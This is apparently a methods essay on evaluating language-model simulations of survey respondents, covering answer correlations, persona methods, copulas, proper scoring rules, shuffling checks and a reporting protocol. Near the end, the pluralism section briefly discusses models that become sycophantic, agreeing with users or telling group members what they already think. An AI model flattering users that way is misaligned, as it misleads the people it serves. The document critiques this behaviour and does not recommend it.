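Persona prompting did slightly better on the pattern of correlations, while fine-tuning did slightly better on their size. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting did better on both. But both methods were far from the human result, which matters more than their ranking. Fine-tuning improved the share of each answer, but its correlations were still nowhere near the human ones.

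These are correlations between the averages of ten subgroups, not between the opinions of individuals. The researchers couldn't have calculated individual-level correlations from the model's answers, because they sampled each question separately and so had no way to link a simulated answer to one question with an answer to another. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest generating whole completed questionnaires instead.

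Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the *ecological fallacy*. In the example with shares of 55% and 45%, the group with more support for one statement also has more support for the other, so the group averages are perfectly correlated. Yet the correlation among individuals could be as low as −0.8. This can also happen with ten groups.

Correlations between averages also tend to be much stronger than correlations between individuals' answers, because averaging removes most of the variation between individuals. Their size can be estimated from the shuffled row in the table. Shuffling ten values produces correlations with a variance of 1/9, and 0.78² + 1/9 ≈ 0.849², so an error of 0.849 implies that the human correlations are typically about 0.78. One person's opinions on different subjects are rarely so closely related.

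### Simulated people who follow the party line

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, a November 2026 study by Geonwoo Bang, Dongho Kim and Moohong Min, measures correlations between the answers of individual simulated people. The researchers described each respondent to a model by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then drew one answer to each question. They used three US surveys, each covering several unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, simulated all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol simulated one.

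The table gives each statistic as a multiple of the human value. The last column compares two separate human samples to show how much the statistics vary by chance.

| Statistic | Simulated people | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6 to 4.6 | 0.98 to 1.08 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Share of variance explained by party (η²) | 2.5 to 7.6 | 1.01 to 1.20 |
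| Standard deviation within each party | 0.4 to 0.9 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

In Converse's terms, the models simulated a population of ideologues. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on all four statistics, so greater capability doesn't seem to solve the problem. But it also answered all of a person's questions in one reply, while the other models answered each separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its later ones more consistent with them.

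Matching the human share of each answer did not bring the correlations between opinions down to human levels. Bang, Kim and Min first recalibrated the answers to each question so that their overall shares matched the human ones. On a survey of 14 questions about five issues, unrelated opinions were still 1.54 times as correlated as among humans for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma. Matching the shares separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans removed the excess gap between the parties but left these figures at 1.21 and 2.03. This adjustment changes how many Democrats give each answer but largely preserves their order from most to least liberal, so if the model makes the same Democrats the most liberal on every issue, they will largely remain so.

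Telling the models that real people often hold mixed views didn't help much either. It reduced the correlations between unrelated issues by at most about 15%, and it made members of the same party even more alike.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found the same excess in Europe with much fuller profiles. They described 14,000 respondents from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 facts that included personal values, and simulated answers to 15 attitude questions. To summarise how the answers go together, they calculated an effective number of dimensions. For M questions, this equals

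M / (1 + (M − 1)c)

where c is the average squared correlation between two different questions. It is 15 if the 15 questions are all unrelated and 1 if they all move together perfectly. The human answers had 9.67 dimensions, Gemini's had 5.03 and GPT-5-mini's had 5.31. According to the formula, the typical correlation was about 0.20 among the humans, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

Suchecki and Florès suggest that the models apply a few stated values to many different questions, which would make the answers correlate with one another. For example, caring for nature accounted for 62% of what the profile could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers on personal responsibility for climate change. Among humans it accounted for 25%, less than a person's country did. The models' answers also correlated only weakly with the real answers of the people they were simulating (0.28 and 0.26), compared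 with 0.44 for a regression that used the same facts.

### How random answers can make correlations look right

An evaluator who looks only at correlations can mistake noise for realism. Suppose again that every answer consists of a stable opinion plus independent noise. Let ρ be the *retest reliability*, the correlation between people's first and second answers to the same question, and suppose it is equal for two questions. Then

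correlation between answers = ρ × correlation between stable opinions

If people's stable opinions on two issues have a correlation of 0.3, and their answers to each question have a reliability of 0.7, their answers will have a correlation of 0.21. A model whose simulated people have stable opinions with a correlation of 0.6, twice the true value, will also produce 0.21 if the reliability of their answers is only 0.35. Each simulated person is too consistent across issues, but their erratic answers lower the correlation enough to hide this.

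Bang, Kim and Min observed this with Qwen. The table shows results on the 14-question survey after they matched the shares within each party. The last column gives the error over all the correlations.

| Simulated people | Reliability relative to humans | Correlation between unrelated issues relative to humans | Correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profile | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| More random answers | 0.34 | 0.86 | 1.48 |
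| Less random answers | 0.94 | 1.66 | 2.54 |
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

Adding randomness gave the lowest error of the three simulations, but only by making the simulated people much less consistent over time than real people. Most of the survey's respondents answered the same questions again ten days later, and in 8.1% of cases they had moved to the other side of the scale. In the versions with the best combined scores for correlation and reliability, including some with invented life stories, the simulated people switched sides in about 15% to 18% of cases. A researcher using these versions to study changes of opinion would find roughly twice as much change as there really was.

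Evaluations therefore need to report reliability alongside any correlation result. But reliability isn't enough by itself, because Gemma's ordinary simulated people were almost exactly as reliable as humans, yet their opinions on unrelated issues were twice as correlated as humans' opinions were.

### Adding stable differences between people

If noise can't supply the missing variety, each simulated person needs lasting individual differences. Bang, Kim and Min add three things to each description: how closely the person follows politics, how important six basic values are to them, and how their view on each issue compares with the views of people who share their politics. A Democrat might be "somewhat more conservative" than those people on climate policy and "noticeably more liberal" on banks. Following Converse, they make such departures more common for people who pay little attention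 to politics. They then make each person's answers less random and match the shares giving each answer within each party.

The assumption here is that inattentive people have unusual but stable opinions, instead of answering at random. Retest reliability was 0.75 for independents and 0.65 for strong partisans, so people with weaker party attachment were no less consistent. This gives the assumption some support, if strength of party attachment is a fair guide to political engagement.

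For a fair comparison, the researchers estimated the correlation error of each method at the same reliability, 90% of the human level.

| Survey and model | New method | Best alternative | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 policy questions, Qwen | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| 14 policy questions, Gemma | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
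| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The new method had the lowest error in all six cases, although its lead in the last could be due to chance. Its error was still well above that of a second human sample in all six. The method requires published poll results for each party and a description of the person's position on every issue. When the researchers described positions on only three of the five issues, the other two remained about as strongly correlated with everything else as before. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method did worse than an alternative once the shares within parties were matched, because the model applied each stated quirk to every question on that issue.

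Simulated people also still react too strongly to messages. In an experiment where news-style text framed an issue in a particular way, real people's answers moved by 0.10 standard deviations. The answers of Qwen's ordinary simulated people moved by 0.64, and those of the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48.

A more basic limit is that the quirks are random. The method might describe a Democrat as unusually conservative on taxes, whatever the views of the real respondent whose demographics it uses. On Qwen, most of the improvement in correlations didn't require the model to read the quirks. Shifting its answer probabilities directly by random amounts for each person and issue gave an error of 1.74, compared with 1.65 for the method and 2.51 for ordinary profiles. On Gemma, the same shifts made almost no difference. The method can therefore give a simulated public a more realistic mixture of opinions,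 but it adds no information about who holds them, and its random quirks probably make predictions about individuals worse.

### Scoring a whole set of answers

Proper scoring rules can test combinations of answers if the model gives a probability for each possible combination. The log score of a person's whole questionnaire splits into one term per question:

−log p(y₁, …, y_m | x) = −Σ log p(y_j | x, y₁, …, y_{j−1})

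Here x is the information the model has about the person at the start, and y₁ to y_m are the person's answers. The evaluator asks for a forecast of the first answer, reveals the real one, then asks for a forecast of the second, and so on. In the population where support for the carbon tax and for free school meals always coincide, a correct model scores 0.693 for the first answer and 0 for the second, while a model that treats the two views as unrelated scores 0.693 for each. If a model has the correct shares for two questions but ignores the link between them, its total score is higher than the correct model's, on average, by the mutual information between the answers.

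Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, train a language model with this score. They shuffle the questions each time because a language model's probabilities for a full questionnaire can depend on the order of the questions.

Many chatbots return answers without probabilities. Two other proper scores need only a sample of simulated questionnaires. Let X and X′ be two questionnaires drawn independently from the simulation, and y a real person's answers. The *energy score* is

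E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two sets of answers. The first term is low when the simulated people are close to the real one. Without the second term, a model could gain by making everyone alike. The *variogram score* compares differences between pairs of answers:

Σ (|y_i − y_j|^r − E|X_i − X_j|^r)²

The sum runs over all pairs of questions, and r is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. The table shows these scores for the population where the two views always coincide, with support coded as 1 and opposition as 0. Lower scores are better in every column.

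| Forecast | Brier score per question | Log score | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.354 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.427 | 0.25 |
| Never coincide | 0.25 | infinite | 0.646 | 1 |

The forecasts get the same Brier score on the separate questions, while the other three scores rank them correctly. The variogram score depends only on the differences between a person's answers, so a forecast that everyone supports both policies also scores 0. An evaluator should therefore use the variogram score alongside scores for the separate questions.

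A single score for the whole questionnaire doesn't reveal whether a model gets the shares wrong or the combinations wrong. Huang and colleagues derive a split that does. Let T be the true distribution of complete questionnaires and Q the simulated one, and let Q* be the distribution closest to Q that has the true shares for every question. Provided that Q gives some probability to every combination,

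KL(T‖Q) = KL(T‖Q*) + KL(Q*‖Q)

The first term on the right is the error that would remain after correcting all the shares, and the second is the error from the shares. If a model gives 50% support for each policy but treats the policies as unrelated, the second term is zero, so the model's whole error of 0.693 comes from the combinations.

Their method uses the same idea. One model learns the shares, and another learns from complete questionnaires which answers go together. The method then reweights whole simulated questionnaires until they match those shares. The table shows Jensen–Shannon divergences from the real answers in one of their tests, on a survey of teachers in countries absent from the training data.

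| Training | Separate questions | Combinations of answers |
|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.012 | 0.150 |
| Each question after the earlier ones | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| Combined method | 0.012 | 0.013 |

Models trained on separate questions accurately reproduced the share of people who gave each answer, but did poorly at reproducing the combinations of answers that individuals gave. This test is easier than one covering unrelated political issues, because all the questions concern teachers' confidence in their own abilities and the models learned from 12,000 teachers' complete answers.

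### A statistical model that can't read the questions

Statisticians have long had tools for generating correlated answers. A *Gaussian copula* gives each simulated person one random number per question, drawn from normal distributions whose correlations the researcher estimates from real answers. A cutoff then turns each number into an answer, and the researcher sets the cutoffs so that the shares come out right. For two questions with 50% support each, the fraction of people who support both is

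¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

where ρ is now the correlation between the two random numbers. This gives 50% for ρ = 1, 25% for ρ = 0 and 0% for ρ = −1. The copula has no information about what the questions mean.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares this method with 37 language models, using the same Lithuanian workplace survey and kind of profiles as the researchers' test of decision models. The language models answered for 100 employees, and the researchers fitted a copula to the other 163 employees' answers. The overall score combines the accuracy of the shares and correlations with three other comparisons, such as whether attitudes to change appear to affect work performance through engagement.

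| Source of the answers | Overall score | Shares | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 0.886 | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Copula fitted to other employees | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Best language model (MiniMax-M3) | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Each question drawn independently | 0.444 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

The copula tied with the best language model and beat the other 36, but the tie depends on how much weight each comparison receives. Giving more weight to group differences and to the effect through engagement put the best language model clearly ahead, at 0.80 against the copula's 0.70. Drawing the answer to each question independently matched the share of people giving each answer almost perfectly but produced no correlations between answers.

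Like the demographic baselines, the copula had the advantage of real answers to the same questions. To test whether the profiles were useful, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave another version of the copula the 11 facts in each profile, but its overall score on new respondents didn't improve. The language models therefore probably worked out most of their correlations from the wording of the questions. That ability would be valuable for a survey that nobody has run yet, but it involves recognizing which questions are related, not knowing what each employee thinks.

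A simple classifier could also tell the language models' answers from real employees' answers almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 0.99. The simulated employees avoided the ends of the rating scales and answered questions about separate aspects of working life as if they all measured a single attitude. Unreliability didn't cause these differences, because most of the models that the researchers retested repeated their answers at least as consistently as people do.

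Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, reached a similar result by matching each real person to the simulated person with the closest answers to 100 questions. They focused on the people whose matches were furthest away. On their measure, a value of 1 means the simulation is as close to these people as another human sample would be, and higher values mean a worse match.

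| Source of the answers | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each question drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Even independent draws came closer to real people than the language models did. The statistical methods had a larger advantage here because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents used to score them. With stronger models and longer answer histories, some language models matched or slightly outperformed the independent draws, but none outperformed the copula. An existing measure based on correlations did not detect the problem and rated the independent draws about as highly as real human data.

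A model can match the strength of the correlations between people's answers without matching their pattern. In their later test of decision models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that most came closer than ordinary language models to the human strength of correlation, but the decision models were worse at reproducing which questions group together. On a similarity measure where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.39 and 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the median ordinary model and 0.97 for the same employees' real answers.

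## Which metrics reward knowing who believes what

A model can do well on overall shares, on accuracy and even on the correlations between answers without much information about who holds which view. To measure that information, an evaluator needs a metric that meets four requirements:

1. It gets worse when someone shuffles correct predictions among the people who answered the same question.
2. Only the true conditional probabilities get the best score.
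3. Exaggerating correct probabilities doesn't improve it.
4. Adding randomness to correct predictions doesn't improve it.

Shuffling keeps every prediction for a question and changes only which person it belongs to, so a metric that shuffling leaves unchanged can't depend on who believes what. Any distance between overall shares is such a metric. Ahn and colleagues found that most studies check nothing beyond the overall distribution. Of the 52 empirical papers they reviewed, 35 checked only the average answer to each question and 11 went as far as the distribution of answers. Predictions have to be shuffled within each question, since moving them between questions would also destroy a model's information about which statements are popular.

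Some metrics change when predictions are shuffled between people, but most of the score still comes from something other than knowing who believes what. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, the digital twins reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. Predicting each question's average answer for everyone reached 92.6%, and shuffling those predictions would not change the score.

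A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only the true probabilities get the best expected score. This matters because developers train and choose models by their scores, and if several predictors tie for the best score, developers may end up with any of them. The true probabilities depend on what information the model is given. If 90% of group A agrees with a statement and the model is given only a person's group, it should forecast a 90% chance of agreement for every member of group A, including the tenth who disagree.

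If a model's probabilities are correct, a metric that meets the requirement about the best score also meets the one about exaggeration. Exaggeration still needs a separate check because many evaluations score single answers, and exaggeration can then raise the score, as the majority-answer effect shows. Measures of consistency have a similar flaw. Bang, Kim and Min reduced the randomness of ordinary simulated respondents' answers to make them as consistent as real respondents, and the simulated members of each party converged on that party's most common pattern of answers.

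Randomness can also improve a metric without adding any information. In the earlier group split 60 to 40, answering at random in those proportions matched the overall shares but got fewer individuals right than always answering "agree". Adding independent noise with an average of zero to a forecast worsens its expected Brier score by the variance of the noise, and it can't improve the expected log score either. A proper score still improves when an overconfident model becomes less certain, as it should.

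### The metrics compared

The table applies eight metrics to the population in which 90% of group A and 10% of group B agree. Accuracy scores each person's most likely answer, with half credit for a tie. The η² gap is the stereotyping index from the section on group differences.

| Metric | Correct | Constant | Reversed | Exaggerated | Muted | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All five |
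| Average group distance | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Correct |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% | Correct, exaggerated, muted |
| Ranking (AUC) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Correct, exaggerated, muted |
| Resolution | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | All but constant |
| η² gap | 0 | −0.64 | 0 | +0.36 | −0.60 | Correct, reversed |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Correct |
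| Log score | 0.325 | 0.693 | 2.083 | infinite | 0.551 | Correct |

Accuracy, AUC and resolution can't distinguish the correct predictor from the exaggerated or muted one. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that adjusting forecasts without changing their order leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from ties. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* shows that the AUC need not be proper. The AUC is still useful for finding information that poor calibration hides, as in Cruz and colleagues' income forecasts.

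The average group distance also puts the correct predictor alone in first place, but only for the groups that the evaluator chose. Suppose again that everyone in the older half of group A agrees and 80% of the younger half do. Three ways of forecasting for group A all give the right share for the group as a whole:

| Forecast for older members | Forecast for younger members | Distance for group A | Brier score in group A |
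|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 0.12 |

The Brier score ranks them correctly even though the evaluator didn't know that age mattered. Proper scores are therefore the best general choice, but evaluators should still report how each score splits into calibration and person-level resolution.

### The shuffling check

An evaluator can run the shuffling test on real forecasts, and a formula published by J. F. Yates in 1982 gives the result in advance. Let F be the forecast and Y the answer. The average squared difference between them equals the variance of the difference plus the square of its average. Expanding the variance gives

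Brier = Var(F) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(F, Y) + (F̄ − Ȳ)²

where F̄ and Ȳ are the averages. Shuffling forecasts among people leaves both variances and both averages as they were. Only the covariance changes, and averaged over all possible shuffles it becomes exactly zero. The Brier score therefore rises by 2Cov(F, Y) on average.

| Predictor | Var(F) | Cov(F, Y) | Brier score | After shuffling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
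| Correct | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.41 | +0.32 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.73 | 0.41 | −0.32 |
| Exaggerated | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Muted | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.26 | +0.08 |

A change of zero means the forecasts have no linear relationship with who agrees, and a negative change means they have the direction wrong. But a larger change doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts. The exaggerated predictor has a larger change than the correct one because confident forecasts add more error when they are assigned to the wrong people. Ranking models by the size of the change would reward exaggeration, so the change is useful as a diagnostic but not as a score.

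The change in score is more informative when compared with the variance of the forecasts. If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the answers equals its own variance, so shuffling raises the score by exactly twice that variance. This holds for the correct predictor but not for the other two. The exaggerated predictor's score rises by 0.40, while twice its variance is 0.50, and the muted predictor's score rises by 0.08, while twice its variance is 0.02. A predictor can pass this test without being calibrated, since errors at different forecasts can cancel.

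Yates's formula also shows when forecasts further from the average help. If a predictor's average forecast matches the question's overall share, its Brier score is better than that of forecasting the overall share for everyone by 2Cov(F, Y) − Var(F). This improvement is 0.16 for the correct predictor and 0.15 for the exaggerated one. Yates advised forecasters to keep the variance of their forecasts as low as they could without ignoring what they know.

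Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, rewrites the formula as three terms that are never negative and are all zero for a forecaster who knows every answer in advance. One is (σ_F − σ_Y)², the squared gap between the standard deviations of forecasts and answers. Nobody predicting opinions knows every answer in advance, so a gap should not count as a fault here. This term is 0.01 for the correct predictor and zero for the exaggerated one.

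Individual shuffles help show whether a result could be due to chance. If the correct predictor's forecasts were unrelated to the answers, the change for 100 people would vary by about 0.04 from one shuffle to the next, so a change of 0.32 is far outside that range. Ahn and colleagues used 10,000 shuffles to test GPT-4.1's predictions this way.

Wang, Shan and Ku shuffled the profiles in the prompts to test whether a model needs the right person's details. When the models had no earlier answers to work from, adding either the respondent's own profile or a stranger's brought the overall shares 8 to 10 percentage points closer to the human ones. But the models reproduced 40% of the real group differences in the Pew survey when given respondents' own profiles, and only about 1% when given strangers' profiles. Better overall shares after adding personas are therefore weak evidence that a model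 uses the personas to work out who believes what.

### Equal resolution, unequal value

Resolution summarizes a set of forecasts in one number, so two models can have the same resolution but be useful for different decisions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives a medical example that also applies to a campaign. In the campaign version, half of a population supports a cause. One model gives a sixth of people a 0% chance of supporting it, two thirds a 50% chance and a sixth a 100% chance. Another gives half of the people a 21% chance and the other half a 79% chance. Both models are perfectly calibrated and have a resolution of 1/12.

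Suppose the campaign gains 1 for each supporter it writes to, and each letter costs t. It should write to everyone whose chance of support, q, is above t, for an expected gain of q − t per letter.

| Cost of a letter | Gain per 1,000 people, three-level model | Gain per 1,000 people, two-level model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 292 | 269 |
| 0.50 | 83 | 144 |

When letters are cheap, the three-level model is better because it rules out only the people who certainly don't support the cause. When letters are expensive, its 50% forecasts don't help. If every cost from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the two models would tie, because the gain from a person with chance q of supporting the cause, averaged over those costs, is q²/2, and both models have the same average q². The three-level model does better on the log score, with a resolution of 0.231 against 0.177, because that score gives more weight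 to forecasts near certainty.

One set of forecasts is at least as good as another for every decision only if, after recalibration, it is a *mean-preserving spread* of the other. That is, the two sets have the same average, and someone could produce the second from the first by merging people who had different forecasts. The correct predictor's forecasts are a mean-preserving spread of the constant predictor's. This isn't true of the campaign's two models in either direction, so the better choice depends on the price of a letter. Bröcker connects resolution to an older version of this idea, which DeGroot and Fienberg called sufficiency. An evaluator who knows what decision a model will support should report the model's value for that decision as well as its score.

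### Estimating the scores

The total score is easy to estimate because each person's answer adds one term, and it doesn't require estimating the share of a small group. On one question, the correct predictor's lead over the muted one reaches two standard errors with about 16 people. Its lead over the exaggerated one takes about 144 people to reach that level, because the exaggerated predictor scores slightly better than the correct one for nine people in ten and much worse for the tenth.

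Splitting the score is harder because small bins inflate both the reliability and the resolution terms, as the section on calibration explained. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that for squared calibration error this bias disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (2019) reports only a less biased version of the reliability term, which it credits to Ferro and Fricker. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) offers estimators that work for any proper score and have a bias that shrinks in proportion to the sample size. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) estimates how uncertain each term is.

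*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates miscalibration without bins. Forecasts' miscalibration equals the improvement in score from the best possible recalibration, so an evaluator can fit a recalibration on some people and measure the improvement on others. An imperfect recalibration improves the score less than the best one would, so the estimate is too low on average. In any one sample, it can still exceed the true value by chance. If a fitted recalibration turned the muted predictor's 60% and 40% into 80% and 20%, the Brier score would fall from 0.18 to 0.10, giving an estimated miscalibration of 0.08 when the true value is 0.09. The estimate of resolution, 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, would also be slightly low.

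Reporting reliability and resolution separately is worthwhile because a score can improve through better calibration alone. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained classifiers on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 judgments of each sentence pair. Softening every label by the same amount reduced the reliability term from 0.033 to 0.012 but raised resolution only from 0.160 to 0.161. Training on people's actual votes gave a reliability term of 0.005 and a resolution of 0.171. Resolution here measures differences between texts, not people, but the same comparison would show when a model of opinions had only become more cautious.

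#### Models that return only answers

When a model won't state probabilities, the evaluator has to ask it several times about the same person and use the share of "agree" replies as the forecast. Chance variation in the replies worsens the model's score. With m replies per person, the correct predictor's expected Brier score is 0.09 × (1 + 1/m), so with fewer than nine replies it scores worse than the exaggerated predictor. Subtracting f(1 − f)/(m − 1) from each person's score, where f is the share of "agree" replies, removes this penalty on average but requires at least two replies per person.

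#### Confidence intervals

If a model misjudges somebody's politics, it will probably be wrong about that person on many questions, so one person's answers are not independent evidence. Suppose 1,000 people each answer 50 questions, and the scores of any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the average score is then 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times what it would be for independent answers, so the 50,000 answers give as precise an average as about 14,500 independent ones.

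To estimate the uncertainty in a metric, the evaluator should resample people, keeping each person's answers together, and recompute the metric each time. Ahn and colleagues did this 2,000 times for the retest correlation in Twin-2K-500 and got an interval from 0.602 to 0.623 around their estimate of 0.612. If the claim extends to new questions, the evaluator should resample questions too.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They simulated comparisons between a model that answered like the human raters and a copy with 30% of its ratings randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings on 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated, the difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.045 when the researchers resampled whole raters. The p-value fell to 0.019 when they resampled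 raters separately for each conversation, which overstates the evidence. On a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the total number of ratings needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when the resampling took the batches into account.

#### How many annotators

The number of people needed per item depends on the metric. In Kohli's experiment, training on ten people's votes per item achieved 91% of the possible improvement in matching the vote shares, but only 74% of the possible improvement in recognising which items divide people. Training on twenty people's votes raised these figures to 94% and 89%. Pandita and colleagues found that measures of the whole distribution usually needed 40 to 100 ratings of each item, although on two of their three datasets these measures needed fewer ratings in total than accuracy did. Neither result sets a minimum for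 person-by-person scoring, which can use a single answer per person as long as there are enough people.

Person-by-person scoring requires records of who gave each answer, and these are often missing. *Whose Gold?* (2026) had to exclude two of the four datasets it examined because their creators had discarded the annotators' identities. *RADIUS* (2026), which proposes a set of measures for simulated surveys, says that one-to-one links between simulated and real respondents are rarely available. Without such links, an evaluator can report overall and group shares but can't support a claim about individuals.

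Very active annotators can also dominate an average. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) therefore calculates its score for each annotator and then averages over annotators.

### Choosing a metric for a use

Ahn and colleagues argue that the evidence a simulation needs depends on what researchers claim for it. The table applies this to four common uses.

| Use | What has to be right | Main measure | Comparison |
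|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a poll | Overall shares | Overall distance | Pooled human answers and a second human sample |
| Sampling varied answers | The mix of answers users receive | Overall distance for repeated outputs, or coverage for open-ended text | A second human sample |
| Speaking for a group | Shares within the group and its differences from others | Group distance, with the direction and size of each difference | The model's default answers and a demographic baseline |
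| Personalising | Each person's probabilities | Brier or log score and person-level resolution | Question shares, a demographic baseline and people's retest answers |

Stated percentages are fine for a poll, but they don't show whether users receive varied answers. If a use depends on combinations of answers, the evaluator also needs a multivariate score.

Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how much closer a model's answers get to a group's real answers when it is asked to take the group's perspective. Suppose a model's default is 50% agreement and group A's real figure is 90%. Moving to 90% is a gain of 0.40, moving to 100% gains 0.30, moving to 60% gains 0.10, and moving to 10% loses 0.40. Measuring only how far the answers move would rank the model that goes to 100% first and give the same score to the models that go to 90% and 10%. Wu and Bodhwani also want the gain to persist when the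 instruction is reworded, and the answers to stay largely unchanged on questions where groups hardly differ. The last check is meant to catch invented differences, such as the false divide over confidence in banks.

Adapting a model to a group can cause side effects that opinion scores don't detect. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) measures whether a model adapted to a group also becomes more likely to go along with a user's beliefs. It recommends reporting such shifts alongside each group's gain, since the same amount of training helped some groups more than others. Each version was trained only once, so the differences between groups might not recur.

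### Does pluralism require knowing who believes what?

Matching the overall shares of opinion seems too weak a test for a model that is supposed to represent the people who hold those opinions. The reversed predictor satisfies distributional pluralism for the whole population even though it assigns each group the other group's views. If the two groups were neighbourhoods, a council that consulted the predictor would be wrong about both.

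*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that evaluations of the aggregate test the marginal distribution of a model's outputs, while each user receives answers that depend on what they have said. A chatbot could support both sides of a dispute equally often overall by agreeing with everyone. This is a good reason to test conditional outputs, but it doesn't mean that those outputs should copy the conditional distribution of opinions. A chatbot that told members of group A what 90% of them already think would match their views, but it would also be flattering them. The metrics in this section measure only whether a model can predict what someone believes, not whether it repeats those beliefs back to them.

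The distributional definition of pluralism doesn't require a model to know who believes what. Overton pluralism doesn't either, because a model can set out the reasonable positions without saying who holds them. These may be the better goals for a general assistant that knows nothing about its users.

Another objection is that a metric for knowing who believes what encourages profiling. It gives developers a reason to collect personal data, and a model that scores well could help someone target people by their politics. In Wang, Shan and Ku's Pew sample, four demographic facts uniquely identified 0.1% of respondents, eight earlier answers identified 18%, and the two together identified 90%. The people who disclosed the most sensitive information also got some of the worst results. European data protection law gives special protection to data on religion and ethnic origin, yet in the Pew survey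 the median model reproduced none of the differences in attitude between religious groups.

Evaluators can limit the data they use. Wang, Shan and Ku found that profiles drawn from census records improved the overall shares about as much as respondents' own profiles did in most of the models they tested. Removing a field mainly harmed comparisons based on that field, so a study that doesn't compare religious groups has little reason to disclose anyone's religion. These limits reduce the risk from testing, but not the risk from a model that is good at predicting individuals' politics, and I don't think any choice of metric could reduce that risk.

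Proper scores penalise exaggerated differences, which partly answers the stereotyping objection. But the correct predictor still gives every member of group A a 90% chance of agreeing, and a member who disagrees might fairly call that a stereotype. More information about each person would help if models used it, but they often rely on labels instead. Hiding the labels doesn't easily solve the problem. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential fact about each respondent, the second most influential took its place on 13 of 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed about half of the variation that the profiles explained, and the remaining facts compensated for only 14% to 19% of the loss.

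On balance, pluralism doesn't require knowing who believes what, but many of the claims people make in its name do. To claim that a model's answers are as varied as the public's, a developer needs evidence about the overall distribution of opinions, but to claim that the model can speak for Catholics, or for a particular customer, the developer needs evidence about Catholics or individual customers. The privacy and stereotyping objections are good reasons not to collect or infer more detailed data than the claim requires.

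### A reporting protocol

An evaluation that claims a model knows who believes what could follow these steps:

1. State the claim, the population, what the model was told about each person and how it gave its answers.
2. Use records that link each answer to a person. Keep some people and some questions out of training, and ask a subset of people the same questions twice.
3. Get a probability for every option, person and question. If the model returns only answers, take at least ten per person and correct for the sampling error.
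4. Score three baselines on the same answers: each question's overall shares, a demographic baseline and, where possible, people's own earlier answers. Estimate the shares and the demographic baseline from other respondents.
5. Report the overall distance, the distance for each group with its sample size, and the Brier and log scores. Average within each person before averaging across people.
6. Split the scores within each question, using recalibration fitted on other people. Report how often the recalibration reverses the order of the forecasts.
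7. Shuffle the forecasts within each question, and report the change in the Brier score beside the variance of the forecasts.
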